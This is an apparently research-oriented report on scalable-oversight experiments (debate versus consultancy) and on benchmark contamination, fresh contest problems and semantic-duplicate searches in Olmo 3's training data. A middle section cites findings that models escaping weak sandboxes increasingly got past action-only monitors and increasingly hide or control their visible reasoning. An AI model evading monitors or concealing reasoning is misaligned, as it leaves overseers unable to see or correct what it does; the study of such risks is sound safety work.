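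The best open-weight models are much closer to the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the best of them three points behind the leading closed model as of September 1, and estimates that they lag by about four months. News stories about open models catching up are usually about this smaller gap. Mozilla calls any model with downloadable weights "open", and found that none of 16 notable open releases included the training data information required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Most of the gap between K2-Horizon and the frontier is therefore also a gap between K2-Horizon and open-weight models whose training data outsiders can't search.

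Some model families are released with much of their training data but not all of it. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron as an example. A researcher could find a leaked problem in the published part, but couldn't rule out leaks in the rest.

K2-Horizon has a similar difficulty, even though its developers call it fully open. The 21.6 terabytes of data listed for download are all for pretraining. For the later stages, the developers instead released the programs that produced the data. Others can rerun these programs, but models wrote much of the data, so a second run may word a problem differently or produce a different problem. The flagship model trained on about 1.9 trillion tokens in midtraining and another 330 billion in supervised post-training, together roughly an eighth of its total. To rule out memorized answers, a researcher should ask for the exact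 text used in those stages.

The training data also came out later than the model. The day after the launch, Cornelißen (2026) noted in *K2 Horizon* that the promised training data was still missing. The developers' November paper lists the pretraining data as released. The relevant date for an oversight experiment is the data's release date.

The family does share one feature with Pythia that suits weak-to-strong experiments. Four of the models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, were trained on the same pretraining corpus, and two pairs of them were trained on identical batches.

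### Why the gap is hard to close

Money is part of the explanation. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3 32B would cost about $2.75 million at rental prices, using 1,024 GPUs for 56 days. They trained it on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3.

The later training stages may be harder to fix. The Marin project released a 67-billion-parameter model called Snowball in October 2026. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) puts it nine to fifteen months behind open-weight models of similar size. He explains that very little high-quality data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other new AI labs buy closed datasets from brokers instead. A project that intends to publish everything generally can't do that. Feuer's estimate and Mozilla's four months can't simply be added, because Feuer compares models of similar size and the closed leaders are probably much larger.

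A larger Olmo does not appear to be coming soon. Ai2 announced four releases for the week of November 30, 2026, covering small language models, agents for research and web navigation, and a multimodal model.

### Debate helped three pairs of models out of five

The 2026 debate study by Elasky and colleagues provides the best evidence that a subject's ability can change the result. They tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger model as the debater and a weaker one as the judge. One copy of the debater, the proposer, solved a problem and argued for its solution. Another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why. The judge then marked the solution right or wrong. The comparison condition, open consultancy, used the same solution but no critic.

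The tasks were 976 programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by macro-F1, the average of one F1 score for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones. Each F1 score combines how many of the solutions in that group the judge identified with how often it was right when it gave that verdict.

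Macro-F1 penalizes a judge that approves everything. Qwen3.5-122B solved 73.7% of the programming problems on its own. A judge that approved all of its solutions would be right 73.7% of the time, but its F1 scores would be 0.85 for correct solutions and 0 for incorrect ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.42.

The table gives each model's solve rate alone and the gain in macro-F1, in points, from using debate instead of consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct debate verdicts for which the judge had done its own checking. The researchers estimated this share from a sample of transcripts for the programming pairs.

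| Debater and judge | Tasks | Solve rates | Gain (95% interval) | Judge checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 31% |
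| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, which Elasky and colleagues describe as the most capable, mainly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. It had no measurable effect on the other two, although gains of up to three to five points could have gone undetected.

Two conditions separated the groups. First, the critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the smaller Qwen pair it was less than a point better. Second, the judge has to check what the critic says. Without a critic, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarized the critic's opinion.

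The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at producing them, but two pairs gained nothing from debate, so this advantage isn't enough to make debate work. The judge's own ability to solve the tasks didn't predict the outcome either. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, yet it made good use of the critic.

A researcher who had tested only the bottom two pairs would have concluded that debate doesn't help. This is a strong reason to include capable subjects, but it rests on five pairs, and Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis. The logic puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, so the results can't fully separate these conditions from general ability.

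The size of the gain is also less certain than it looks in the table. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defense. When Elasky and colleagues removed that and similar advice, the first Qwen pair's gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points because the judge did better in consultancy. They consider 7.3 the more reliable figure. Replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters reduced the gain to 3.3 points, and with both changes the gain was no longer statistically significant.

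None of the five pairs included a fully open model. The Qwen and gpt-oss models have downloadable weights but not open training data, and the Gemini and Claude models are closed. So nobody has checked whether a pair of Olmo models would meet the two conditions. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing for both conditions before using debate to reward a model. A researcher could run the same test on Olmo before a larger experiment.

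### Larger gaps and unwritten reasoning

Oversight seems to become less reliable as the gap in strength between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games: Mafia, debate, a search for backdoors in code, and wargames. It measured the gap in Elo points, the units of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap, but success fell in all four games as the overseen model grew stronger. A success rate measured at a small gap is therefore likely to be too optimistic for a larger one.

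Researchers could create a large gap in ability between overseer and subject using only fully open models, by choosing a weak enough overseer. For example, OLMo 2 32B, which solves 0.9% of AIME 2025, could oversee Olmo 3.1, which solves 78.1%. This is a reasonable design, but weakening the overseer isn't the same as strengthening the subject, because the overseer may fail for a different reason. A weak overseer may not check arguments at all, as happened with gpt-oss-20B. Human experts overseeing a superhuman system will presumably check what they can, and fail on arguments that are too difficult or too long.

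Frontier models also differ in how much of their reasoning an overseer can read. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated tests, the institute told models to escape from weak sandboxes, environments meant to contain them. Recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

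Researchers at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that a model's ability to reason without writing out its steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining. If that holds generally, fully open models should have less of this ability than more capable frontier models. Olmo 3 Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and a judge that reads it may see steps that a frontier model would leave unwritten. The judge's success with Olmo could therefore overstate how well it would oversee a frontier model.

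Unwritten reasoning also creates a problem for experiments on frontier models. When a model correctly answers a hard problem with hardly any visible work, it may have reasoned silently or remembered the answer. The transcript looks the same in both cases, and researchers can't search a closed model's training text for the answer.

### Can a result on an unsearchable model be trusted?

Supporters of fully open models can reply that a finding on a frontier model may come from contamination. This objection applies to the study by Elasky and colleagues because it used CodeContests+, which draws on Codeforces and other public programming contests, and logic puzzles from a published collection. Outsiders can't search the training data of any of the nine models in the study.

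The design gives some protection against the effects of memorized answers. Debate and consultancy started from the same solutions, so a proposer that had memorized one would have had the same advantage in both. The critic took part only in debate, and if it remembered the right answer, it could easily have spotted a wrong one. But the critic and proposer were copies of the same model. Debate helped mostly by getting judges to reject wrong solutions, and the proposer would rarely have given a wrong solution to a problem the model had reliably memorized. Partial memories could still have helped the critic. This argument is weaker for the Claude pair, because the largest change was that the judge accepted more correct solutions.

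Contamination is also only one source of error, and searching the training data doesn't address the others. In earlier work on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, Elasky and Nakasako found that debate led the judge to approve 90% of wrong solutions, compared with 30% when it saw only the solution. They traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. One task asked for a series covering January 1 to January 10 inclusive. Both debaters produced ten entries and the judge approved, but the test marked them wrong because it was written for nine. An automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks, and using Olmo as the subject would not have fixed the tests.

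Elasky and colleagues tried debates on math problems with the larger Qwen pair, then dropped math from the study. In one debate, about sharing candy among 25 students, the proposer arrived at 300 and the critic declared the arithmetic verified, but the official answer was different. In another, the final answer was right, but the critic had accepted the most important step without checking it. The second debate would count as a success if only the final answer were graded. They concluded that such grading is a poor measure of whether oversight works, and suggested grading the reasoning against a rubric instead. Memorization would make this problem worse, since a model that remembers the answer can attach a faulty derivation to it and still get full marks.

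Researchers can at least keep good records of experiments on frontier models. For their main experiments, Elasky and colleagues saved the models' outputs, the exact prompts and the model versions, so readers can look for faulty tests or careless judges even after a developer retires a model. But readers can't tell from a transcript whether the model had seen the problem before. To rule that out while still testing a frontier model, researchers need problems that did not exist when the model was trained.

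## The case for writing new problems instead

If the problems in an oversight experiment are newer than the subject, nobody has to search a corpus for them, and the subject can be a frontier model. But it is hard to find problems that really are new, and to find enough of them.

Researchers get new problems by taking them from recent contests, altering old problems, generating problems with a program, or paying people to write problems and keeping those private. Most of this work tests models' math ability and doesn't involve oversight, but an oversight experiment could get its problems in the same ways.

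### Running a contest as soon as it appears

In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from annual contests. When a contest publishes its problems, they copy them into a standard format, check them by hand for errors, and give each problem to each model four times. A program compares final answers with the answer key, and people grade the proofs. They run the tests within a few days of the contest, and the leaderboard flags any model released after the contest. When they wrote the paper, they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

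Pyeon, Heo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam*, moved even faster. The CSAT is South Korea's university entrance exam, and its writers spend about 40 days in isolation beforehand. In November 2025, the researchers typed up all 46 math questions and began testing within two hours of the exam's release. They tested 24 models and describe the setting as completely free of contamination, which seems right for the questions themselves. They also write that no model could have trained on similar problems, but that doesn't follow, because the exam covers a published syllabus in much the same format every year.

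The exam was also too easy for most oversight experiments. GPT-5 models got perfect scores in some settings, and gpt-oss-20B scored 95.7 out of 100. Elasky and colleagues used gpt-oss-20B as the weaker judge in one of their debate pairs, but a judge that can solve nearly every problem alone hardly needs a debate. AIME 2025 would be no better for this pair, since MathArena lists gpt-oss-20B at 89.2% and the larger gpt-oss-120B at 90.0%. On HMMT, the Harvard-MIT tournament held the same month, they scored 75.0% and 90.0%, so a researcher who needed a gap between judge and debater would choose HMMT.

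### Comparing scores on old and new problems

New problems can also show whether models had memorized the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems that matched GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models did worse on the new set, which suggested that they had partly memorized the old one, but the strongest models showed little drop. GSM1k is now mostly of historical interest because current models solve nearly all problems of this kind.

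Balunovic and colleagues found a similar pattern in contest scores. After they adjusted for how well human contestants did each year, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on AIME 2024 than their AIME 2025 scores would predict. QwQ-32B-Preview exceeded the prediction by about 40 points. The excess was much smaller for HMMT, probably because that contest is less well known and less likely to be in training data.

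The adjustment for difficulty is important because equal scores on two exams are reassuring only if the exams were equally hard. *AI Did Well on the 2025 AIME*, an early blog post about the MathArena results, presented it as somewhat reassuring that the top models scored about the same on both exams.

A drop on newer problems can mislead in the same way. Mahdavi (2025), in *Leveraging Online Olympiad-Level Math Problems for LLMs Training and Contamination-Resistant Evaluation*, collected dated problems from a math forum and found that models did significantly worse on recent ones, possibly because they had seen the older ones in training. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) offers another explanation for one such drop. Its model scored 58.5% on AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's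 training cutoff. The model correctly answered all 11 of the new problems on which it finished reasoning but failed to finish on the other 19, which suggests that the new problems were harder or less familiar.

The same study found weak evidence of slight memorization. On older problems that the model didn't finish, it still gave the right answer 6.6% of the time, compared with never on the new ones. But only 19 of the new problems went unfinished, so there would be about a 27% chance of seeing no right answers even if the rate had stayed at 6.6%.

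### Cutoff dates and release dates

To know that a problem is new to a model, a researcher has to know when the model's training ended. Developers often publish a knowledge cutoff, but outsiders can't verify it for a closed model, and it may apply only to pretraining. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) illustrates this problem with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which Google released in February 2026 with a stated cutoff of January 2025. The 2025 physics olympiad took place in July, after the cutoff but seven months before the release, so its problems could have been in the post-training data. The paper concludes that this risk remains whenever a test came out before the model.

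The release date is therefore safer than the cutoff. It is most reliable for open-weight models, because a developer can't change weights that people have already downloaded. The developer of a closed model could update it without changing its name. Balunovic and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it very unlikely in the few days between a contest and their tests.

However, someone who wants to study a model released in the summer may have to wait more than half a year for a new contest, because most of the contests with numerical answers on MathArena take place between February and May. A stronger model may be released during the wait.

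A contest can also be recent enough to check one model for contamination but not another. *Seirênes* (2026) uses AIME 2025 as the check for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is older than the contest, but relies on AIME 2026 and HMMT 2026 for its newer Qwen3 models.

Some researchers deliberately start from a model older than the test problems. In *AgentMath*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained models to solve math problems using code. To address concerns about contamination, they repeated the work with Llama 3.1 8B, from July 2024, and Qwen2.5-7B, from September 2024. They tested both on contests from February 2025, where the Qwen version scored 79.8% on AIME and 65.9% on HMMT. They argue that the dates rule out "any possibility of data contamination".

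This is true of the base models but not of the fine-tuning data Luo and colleagues added, which includes solutions by DeepSeek-R1-0528, a model newer than both contests. To keep the test problems out, they removed exact copies and training problems that shared many four-word sequences with a test problem. For each test problem, they also removed the five training problems closest in meaning. These filters removed about 8,300 examples and may well have worked. But the argument now depends on searching the training data for test problems, which using new problems was supposed to make unnecessary.

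A benchmark can also be newer than its problems, as MATH is. Luo and colleagues and *Seirênes* both use IMO-AnswerBench, which Google DeepMind released in November 2025. Its 400 problems are rewritten versions of earlier olympiad problems, so *Seirênes* doesn't treat the release date as a guarantee that every problem is new.

### Old versions of new problems

Even a new contest may include a problem that someone has already posted online. Balunovic and colleagues used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web, to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems. They list similar questions for 8 of the 30 AIME problems and 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. Dimitris Papailiopoulos had already reported 2 of the 8 AIME cases.

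The first AIME problem shows how close these can be. As LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *2025 AIME I* gives it, the task is to find the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which the number written 17 divides the number written 97. In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7. A question on Quora already asked in which bases b + 7 divides 9b + 7 without a remainder, which is the contest problem with the first step done. The rest is short:

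9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56

So b + 7 has to divide 56. Since b is greater than 9, b + 7 can only be 28 or 56, which makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

Balunovic and colleagues say that these were mostly easier problems and didn't affect their overall results. That may be enough for ranking models, but it is less reassuring in a small oversight experiment. If the subject solves 15 of the 30 problems, up to eight of those 15 could have a close match online.

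A subject with web access could find these pages. It could also find the contest's official answers on sites such as Art of Problem Solving, whose *2025 AIME I* page collects the problems, answer key and solutions. Experimenters should turn off web access, though with a closed model they have to trust that the developer's setting works.

### Checking new problems against an open corpus

A searchable corpus is still useful when writing new problems, because it can show whether a supposedly new problem already appears in the training data. Olmo 3 is a good test case, because the first AIME exam of 2025 was held on February 6, while Ai2 was still crawling the web for midtraining data. The crawl supplied about 5 billion tokens from scientific, educational and general websites, and the educational sites would probably include contest solutions.

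Ettinger and colleagues describe AIME 2025 as decontaminated, but the Quora question shares almost no wording with the contest problem, so their n-gram filter, decon, probably would not have removed the question.

Anyone can check this for Olmo 3 by searching its training data for the eight pages that Balunovic and colleagues list. Searching for distinctive expressions such as "9b+7" as well as whole sentences would be sensible. Researchers can then drop the affected problems or report them separately.

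The search also helps when the subject is a frontier model, because its developer's crawl may well include the same pages. Finding no match is less informative, because closed developers also train on data that isn't in any public corpus.

Such a check can remove many problems. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) compared 135 AIME problems from 2022 to 2026 with DAPO, one of the four collections behind Olmo 3 RL-Zero's math problems. It found that 53 overlapped with DAPO's training data and two more with its validation data. Removing these left six of the 60 problems from 2022 and 2023, all 60 from 2024 and 2025, and 14 of the 15 from 2026.

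### Rewriting and renumbering old problems

Altering an old problem takes less work than writing a new one. GSM-Symbolic, for example, turns GSM8K problems into templates and fills in new names and numbers. If Janet's ducks lay 20 eggs a day instead of 16, the answer changes from $18 to $26, so a model that memorized $18 will be wrong. But a model that learned the method from a published solution will still solve the problem. MATH-Perturb goes further by changing some problems so that the original method no longer works.

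Balunovic and colleagues object that altered problems still depend on "the same underlying reasoning patterns" as the originals. Developers also train on altered problems. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues generated 100 similar problems for each of the 7,500 in the MATH training set. Training briefly on an equal mix of this data and web text raised the model's score on MATH by 13.2 points. Changing a problem's numbers therefore rules out a memorized answer, but the model may still have memorized the method, which is what an overseer has to judge.

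Rewording a problem is a narrower test than writing a new one, because it checks only whether a model depends on the exact text. Many of the MathArena researchers also worked on *MATHCONSTRUCT* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 121 olympiad-level problems. They had GPT-4o rephrase the problems and compared 12 models' scores on the two versions. Eleven models showed no notable difference, while o1-mini scored 4.0 points (±3.6) higher on the original wording.

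That result would be significant by itself, but with 12 models there is a 46% chance that at least one will cross the usual 5% threshold by luck. The difference was no longer significant after Balunović and colleagues corrected for this. The test left out o1 and o3-mini, the two strongest models in the study. It also can't detect a model that learned how a solution works from its training data, because that model would do equally well on both versions.

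### Generating problems by program

The MathConstruct problems require an object that meets certain conditions, which makes it easy to generate variations. One requires an n-by-n matrix with zeros on the diagonal, positive numbers everywhere else and a rank of at most 3. A program picks n between 6 and 15, and another program checks whether the model's matrix meets the conditions. Varying the 121 problems this way produced 455 versions.

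The best model in the original study, o3-mini, solved 60.5% of the versions on average, but it solved every version of only 41.3% of the problems. A person who finds the general method can usually solve every version of a problem. So an overseer who sees a correct answer to one version shouldn't assume that the subject has a general method. Some failures may be slips, though, since another model in the study did worse as the answers got longer.

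For oversight, the main attraction is a supply of fresh problems and a checker that accepts any valid answer. The checker can still be wrong. After publication, the researchers dropped five problems and corrected the checkers for another five. The underlying problems also come from past competitions, so a model may have trained on the general solution. Developers can also train on a generator's output once the generator is public. Ettinger and colleagues wrote their own generators for Olmo 3's midtraining, with programs to verify the answers.

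### Keeping the problems private

A private test set can stay new for longer, but it is expensive. Balunovic and colleagues note that Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects, needed a $500,000 prize pool to attract contributions. They also object that outsiders can't reproduce results on private sets and that the owners may give only some companies access, citing OpenAI's access to FrontierMath as an example.

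In oversight research, keeping the problems private also prevents readers from checking the debates for careless judges or faulty answer keys. Testing a closed model means sending the problems to its developer. An experimenter could avoid most of these drawbacks by writing new problems for a single experiment, running it once and then publishing everything.

### How many problems an experiment needs

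New contests are short, which may be the biggest problem with using them. If a judge is right half of the time on the 30 problems of one year's AIME, the standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

The standard error is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is about 18 points either way. Balunovic and colleagues report an interval of 8.9 points either way for models that score 50% on AIME, because they count four answers to each of 30 problems as 120 independent trials. This is reasonable for estimating how a model would do if it took the same contest again. But a model that fails a problem once will often fail it again, so the interval is too narrow for a claim about similar problems.

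Oversight experiments usually compare two protocols, such as debate and consultancy, which makes matters worse. If each protocol's judge is right about half the time on a separate set of 30 problems, the difference in accuracy has to be about 25 percentage points to be statistically significant. Using the same problems for both protocols helps, because only the problems judged correctly under one protocol and incorrectly under the other affect the comparison. If there are six of these, all six would have to favor the same protocol, a difference of 20 points, because a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen by chance about 22% of the time.

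Detecting smaller differences takes far more problems. If one protocol is right and the other wrong on a fifth of the problems, an experiment needs about 620 problems, more than 20 years of AIME, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Detecting the 2.1-point gain that Kenton and colleagues got by adding a critic to training would take about 3,500. Combining contests helps somewhat, but the four with numerical answers in MathArena's main results had only 130 problems between them in 2025. The February 2026 HMMT adds 33, according to *USA* (2026), which excludes problems that can't be graded by their final answer.

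The shortage is worse for strong subjects. A model that solves 90% of a year's AIME problems fails about three, so the experiment would measure the judge's ability to catch mistakes on only those three. The experimenter can sample more wrong solutions, but they will come from the same few problems.

Researchers who use a fully open model have many more problems to choose from, since they can use existing ones and discard any that appear in the training data.

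## Does a clean search show that a problem was never seen?

Discarding every problem that appears in the training data only works if the search finds them all. Suppose a researcher searches Olmo 3's training text for a contest problem and finds nothing. Three different claims might seem to follow:

- The training text contains no exact duplicate of the problem.
- It contains no equivalent problem either, however differently worded.
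- The model had no unfair help, so it has to solve the problem by the kind of reasoning the experiment is meant to study.

An exact search that finds nothing supports only the claim that the training data contains no exact copy of the problem. If the model had trained on the Quora version of the 2025 AIME problem about number bases, for example, a search for the contest's wording would still find nothing.

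Unfair help is harder to define. A model that learned algebra from textbooks isn't cheating, any more than a student who has practiced on similar problems is. But an experimenter who wants a subject that reasons better than its overseer needs to know whether the subject is following a solution it has already seen.

### How little rewording it takes

Many filters look for matching runs of 13 consecutive words. If someone replaces the 13th, 26th and 39th words of a 40-word problem with synonyms, the longest unchanged runs are 12 words long, so the filter finds nothing. A filter that looks for shorter runs can also miss the altered copy, which keeps 15 of its 33 eight-word runs, or 45%. That is just below the 50% threshold that Ai2 used for Olmo 3's post-training data.

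Some problems are too short to check this way. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a dataset of research-level math problems, compared its problems with 1,097 benchmark problems by searching for shared runs of 14 and 18 words. It found no overlap, but 19 of the benchmark problems had fewer than 14 words and 51 had fewer than 18. The paper sensibly recorded these as impossible to evaluate instead of counting them as clean. It also added 71 of the dataset's own problems to the benchmark list, and the search found all 71, which is a good check that the program works, but only on exact copies.

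A low match rate is therefore hard to interpret. *MegaMath* (2025) describes an open collection of 371 billion tokens of math-related text, which its developers checked against 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME. They removed documents with a matching 13-gram, which made up about 0.01% of the collection. Either the collection was almost clean or the filter missed most of the benchmark text in it. Similarly, Xu searched three large corpora for 24 benchmarks and found a non-trivial amount of overlapping text for 12 of them. The corpora may still contain reworded copies of the other 12.

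*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports that training Llama 2 models on reworded GSM8K test problems raised their accuracy from 28.7% to 95.3%. In its tests of detection methods, a 10-gram search caught neither reworded nor translated questions from MMLU. Braun cites this work to rule out n-gram search as a complete solution, even for a public corpus.

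*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), a well-known oversight study, ran into the same difficulty when it trained a reward model to grade each step of a math solution and tested it on MATH. The study filtered MATH problems out of its math training data by string matching, but reported that rewordings posted online made it "difficult to make any strong guarantees". It also says that some of the problems were likely in the pretraining data.

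They relied on indirect evidence instead. They saw no clear signs of memorization in the solutions they read. The reward model also regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the solver got right only a few percent of the time. If the solver had memorized the solutions, it would probably have solved those problems more often. Most convincingly, they got similar results on problems that were guaranteed to be uncontaminated.

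### Searching Olmo 3 by meaning

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough search for equivalent problems in an open model's training data. They looked for semantic duplicates, which are training texts worded differently from a test problem where learning to solve the training text is enough to solve the test problem. A harder or more general problem can therefore count as a duplicate.

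One test problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains a function that does the same job, but it uses different variable names and a different method, so an n-gram filter would find little overlap between the two.

They searched about 260 GB of text in three steps:

1. An embedding model turned each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. This took about two days on eight H100 GPUs.
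2. For each test problem, they ranked the training texts by similarity. They took the 100 closest texts from each of five training datasets and, separately, a random 100 from the closest 0.1%.
3. Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a duplicate. Gemini 3 Pro then rechecked the candidates it had flagged, looking at whether the training text supplied the algorithm needed for the test problem.

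Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate among its closest matches, and so did 75.9% of 468 competition problems from CodeForces. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have one. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so it was important to check other matches too.

The researchers checked the first judge against 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. It recognized at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training text posed a more general task, it missed 30.4% of the pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates. The researchers conclude that their figures are lower bounds, since the judge missed more duplicates than it falsely reported and they searched only part of the data.

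That conclusion may be too strong, because a problem counts as contaminated if even one of its many candidates is a duplicate. The judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of unrelated MBPP pairs. At that rate, it would flag at least one of 100 unrelated candidates 99% of the time. The MBPP result still looks solid, because the second judge should have removed many of these errors and about 40% of the sampled MBPP candidates were judged to be duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. The CodeForces figure could be too high or too low, particularly since the judges also accepted training texts that supplied only the key insight for a problem.

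The researchers then ran published decontamination methods on the duplicates they had found. OpenAI's method for GPT-4, which looks for matching strings of 50 characters, removed the most, at 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP ones. Olmo 3's own method removed 5.8% and 0.1%. All the methods together removed 10.9% and 0.6%. The test is somewhat unfair to Olmo 3's method because Ai2 had already filtered much of the data for MBPP problems, so the duplicates left in that part were ones the filter had missed. But the other methods didn't do much better on MBPP.

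However, the researchers found no duplicates for the MuSR benchmark, for which a program and a language model generated long murder mysteries from a logical outline. An unusual format like this one might suit an experimenter who wants problems without equivalents in the training data.

### Half of a logic benchmark in the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues also found exact duplicates from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of 1,000 logic puzzles in which the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house from a list of clues. The dataset that Ai2 used for reinforcement learning on Olmo 3 Instruct contained at least 49.5% of the puzzles word for word, and at least 70% of those with grids of 4 by 4 or larger. Ai2 has since fixed the error.

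Ai2 reported Olmo 3's scores on ZebraLogic, among other benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues write that they used the 8-gram rule to filter the data for all three stages of post-training against their evaluation sets. So even exact copies can remain in a dataset that a developer says it has decontaminated. Searching the released data again is worthwhile, even for benchmarks the developer lists as clean.

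### Duplicates can help with other problems

Fine-tuning experiments in the same study suggest that if a researcher finds duplicates for 40 of 200 test problems, dropping those 40 may not be enough. Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. The table gives accuracy in percent on the half whose duplicates the model had not trained on. For comparison, it includes the model before fine-tuning and models trained on similar texts that weren't duplicates.

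| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 36.9 | 46.4 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.3 | 43.4 | 48.8 |
| Semantic duplicates | 86.0 to 87.9 | 28.4 to 36.8 | 53.6 |
| Similar texts, not duplicates | 65.3 to 68.6 | 22.9 | 48.8 |

On the MuSR benchmark, training Olmo 3 on duplicates of some mysteries raised its accuracy on the others by more than 20 points, so it had learned something about solving this kind of mystery. The researchers call this shallow generalization because scores didn't rise on TrueDetective, a related benchmark. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence, since Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective throughout.

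The results on the other benchmarks are less clear. Semantic duplicates didn't help on ZebraLogic, and the most heavily altered ones made the model worse. Many of the puzzles meant to be unseen were already in the model's training data. On MBPP, the gain of 7.2 points could be chance, since each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Training on MBPP duplicates also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so what the model learned wasn't specific to MBPP.

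Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions for the duplicates, and a better teacher model gave larger gains on MuSR. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the quality of the solutions.

A second experiment used a more realistic amount of duplication. The researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. They applied this rate to MuSR by adding four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries to a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the other 125 mysteries was higher than without duplicates by 11.4 points for Olmo 3 7B, 9.9 for Qwen3 8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5 9B.

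Olmo's result is the least convincing of the three. There was no difference after five passes, and part of the later gap appeared because the model trained without duplicates got worse. The rate is also realistic only for a benchmark as heavily duplicated as MBPP. CodeForces problems had far fewer duplicates, and MuSR had none.

Dropping the problems with matches removes the memorized answers, but the model may keep a skill that it learned from the dropped problems. The remaining problems therefore aren't equivalent to ones from a benchmark the model has never encountered.

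### What is known about math

The benchmarks in that study all test code or logic, so it doesn't measure how many math problems have semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. GSM8K probably resembles MBPP, since its problems are short and elementary and many people have written similar ones. Contest math problems may be more like CodeForces, where harder problems had fewer duplicates.

What should count as a duplicate is also less obvious in math. The problem about Janet's ducks and a copy with different numbers are semantic duplicates, even though their answers differ. By the same reasoning, a textbook exercise about a baker with leftover rolls might count too. An experimenter worried about memorized answers can count only problems with the same answer as duplicates, but one who wants to know whether the subject worked out the method needs a broader definition.

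The closest thing to a measurement for math comes from *DeepMath-103K* (2025), a training set of difficult problems. *DeepMath-103K* started with about 2.9 million questions, compared them by meaning with common math benchmarks, and found high contamination rates. The rate in ordinary web text is probably much lower, since these questions were collected as candidate training problems, but developers do train on such collections. The paper also found that existing math datasets overlap because they draw on the same sources, so a problem that leaks into one is likely to be in several.

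Even official training problems can be too similar to the test problems. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) states that a significant proportion of the problems in some training sets, including MATH's, share very similar concepts or structures with test problems. Qwen2.5-Math's developers removed such problems from their own training data.

This matters for Olmo 3 because its midtraining data includes Ai2's 750,000 variations on the MATH training problems. If some of the originals closely resemble test problems, some of the variations may resemble them even more closely. Ai2 filtered the midtraining data for matches, but its program compares only wording. Nobody seems to have checked whether the variations match MATH test problems in meaning, though the necessary data is public.

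### The parts that nobody has searched by meaning

For Olmo 3, the filtering and the search for semantic duplicates covered different parts of the training data:
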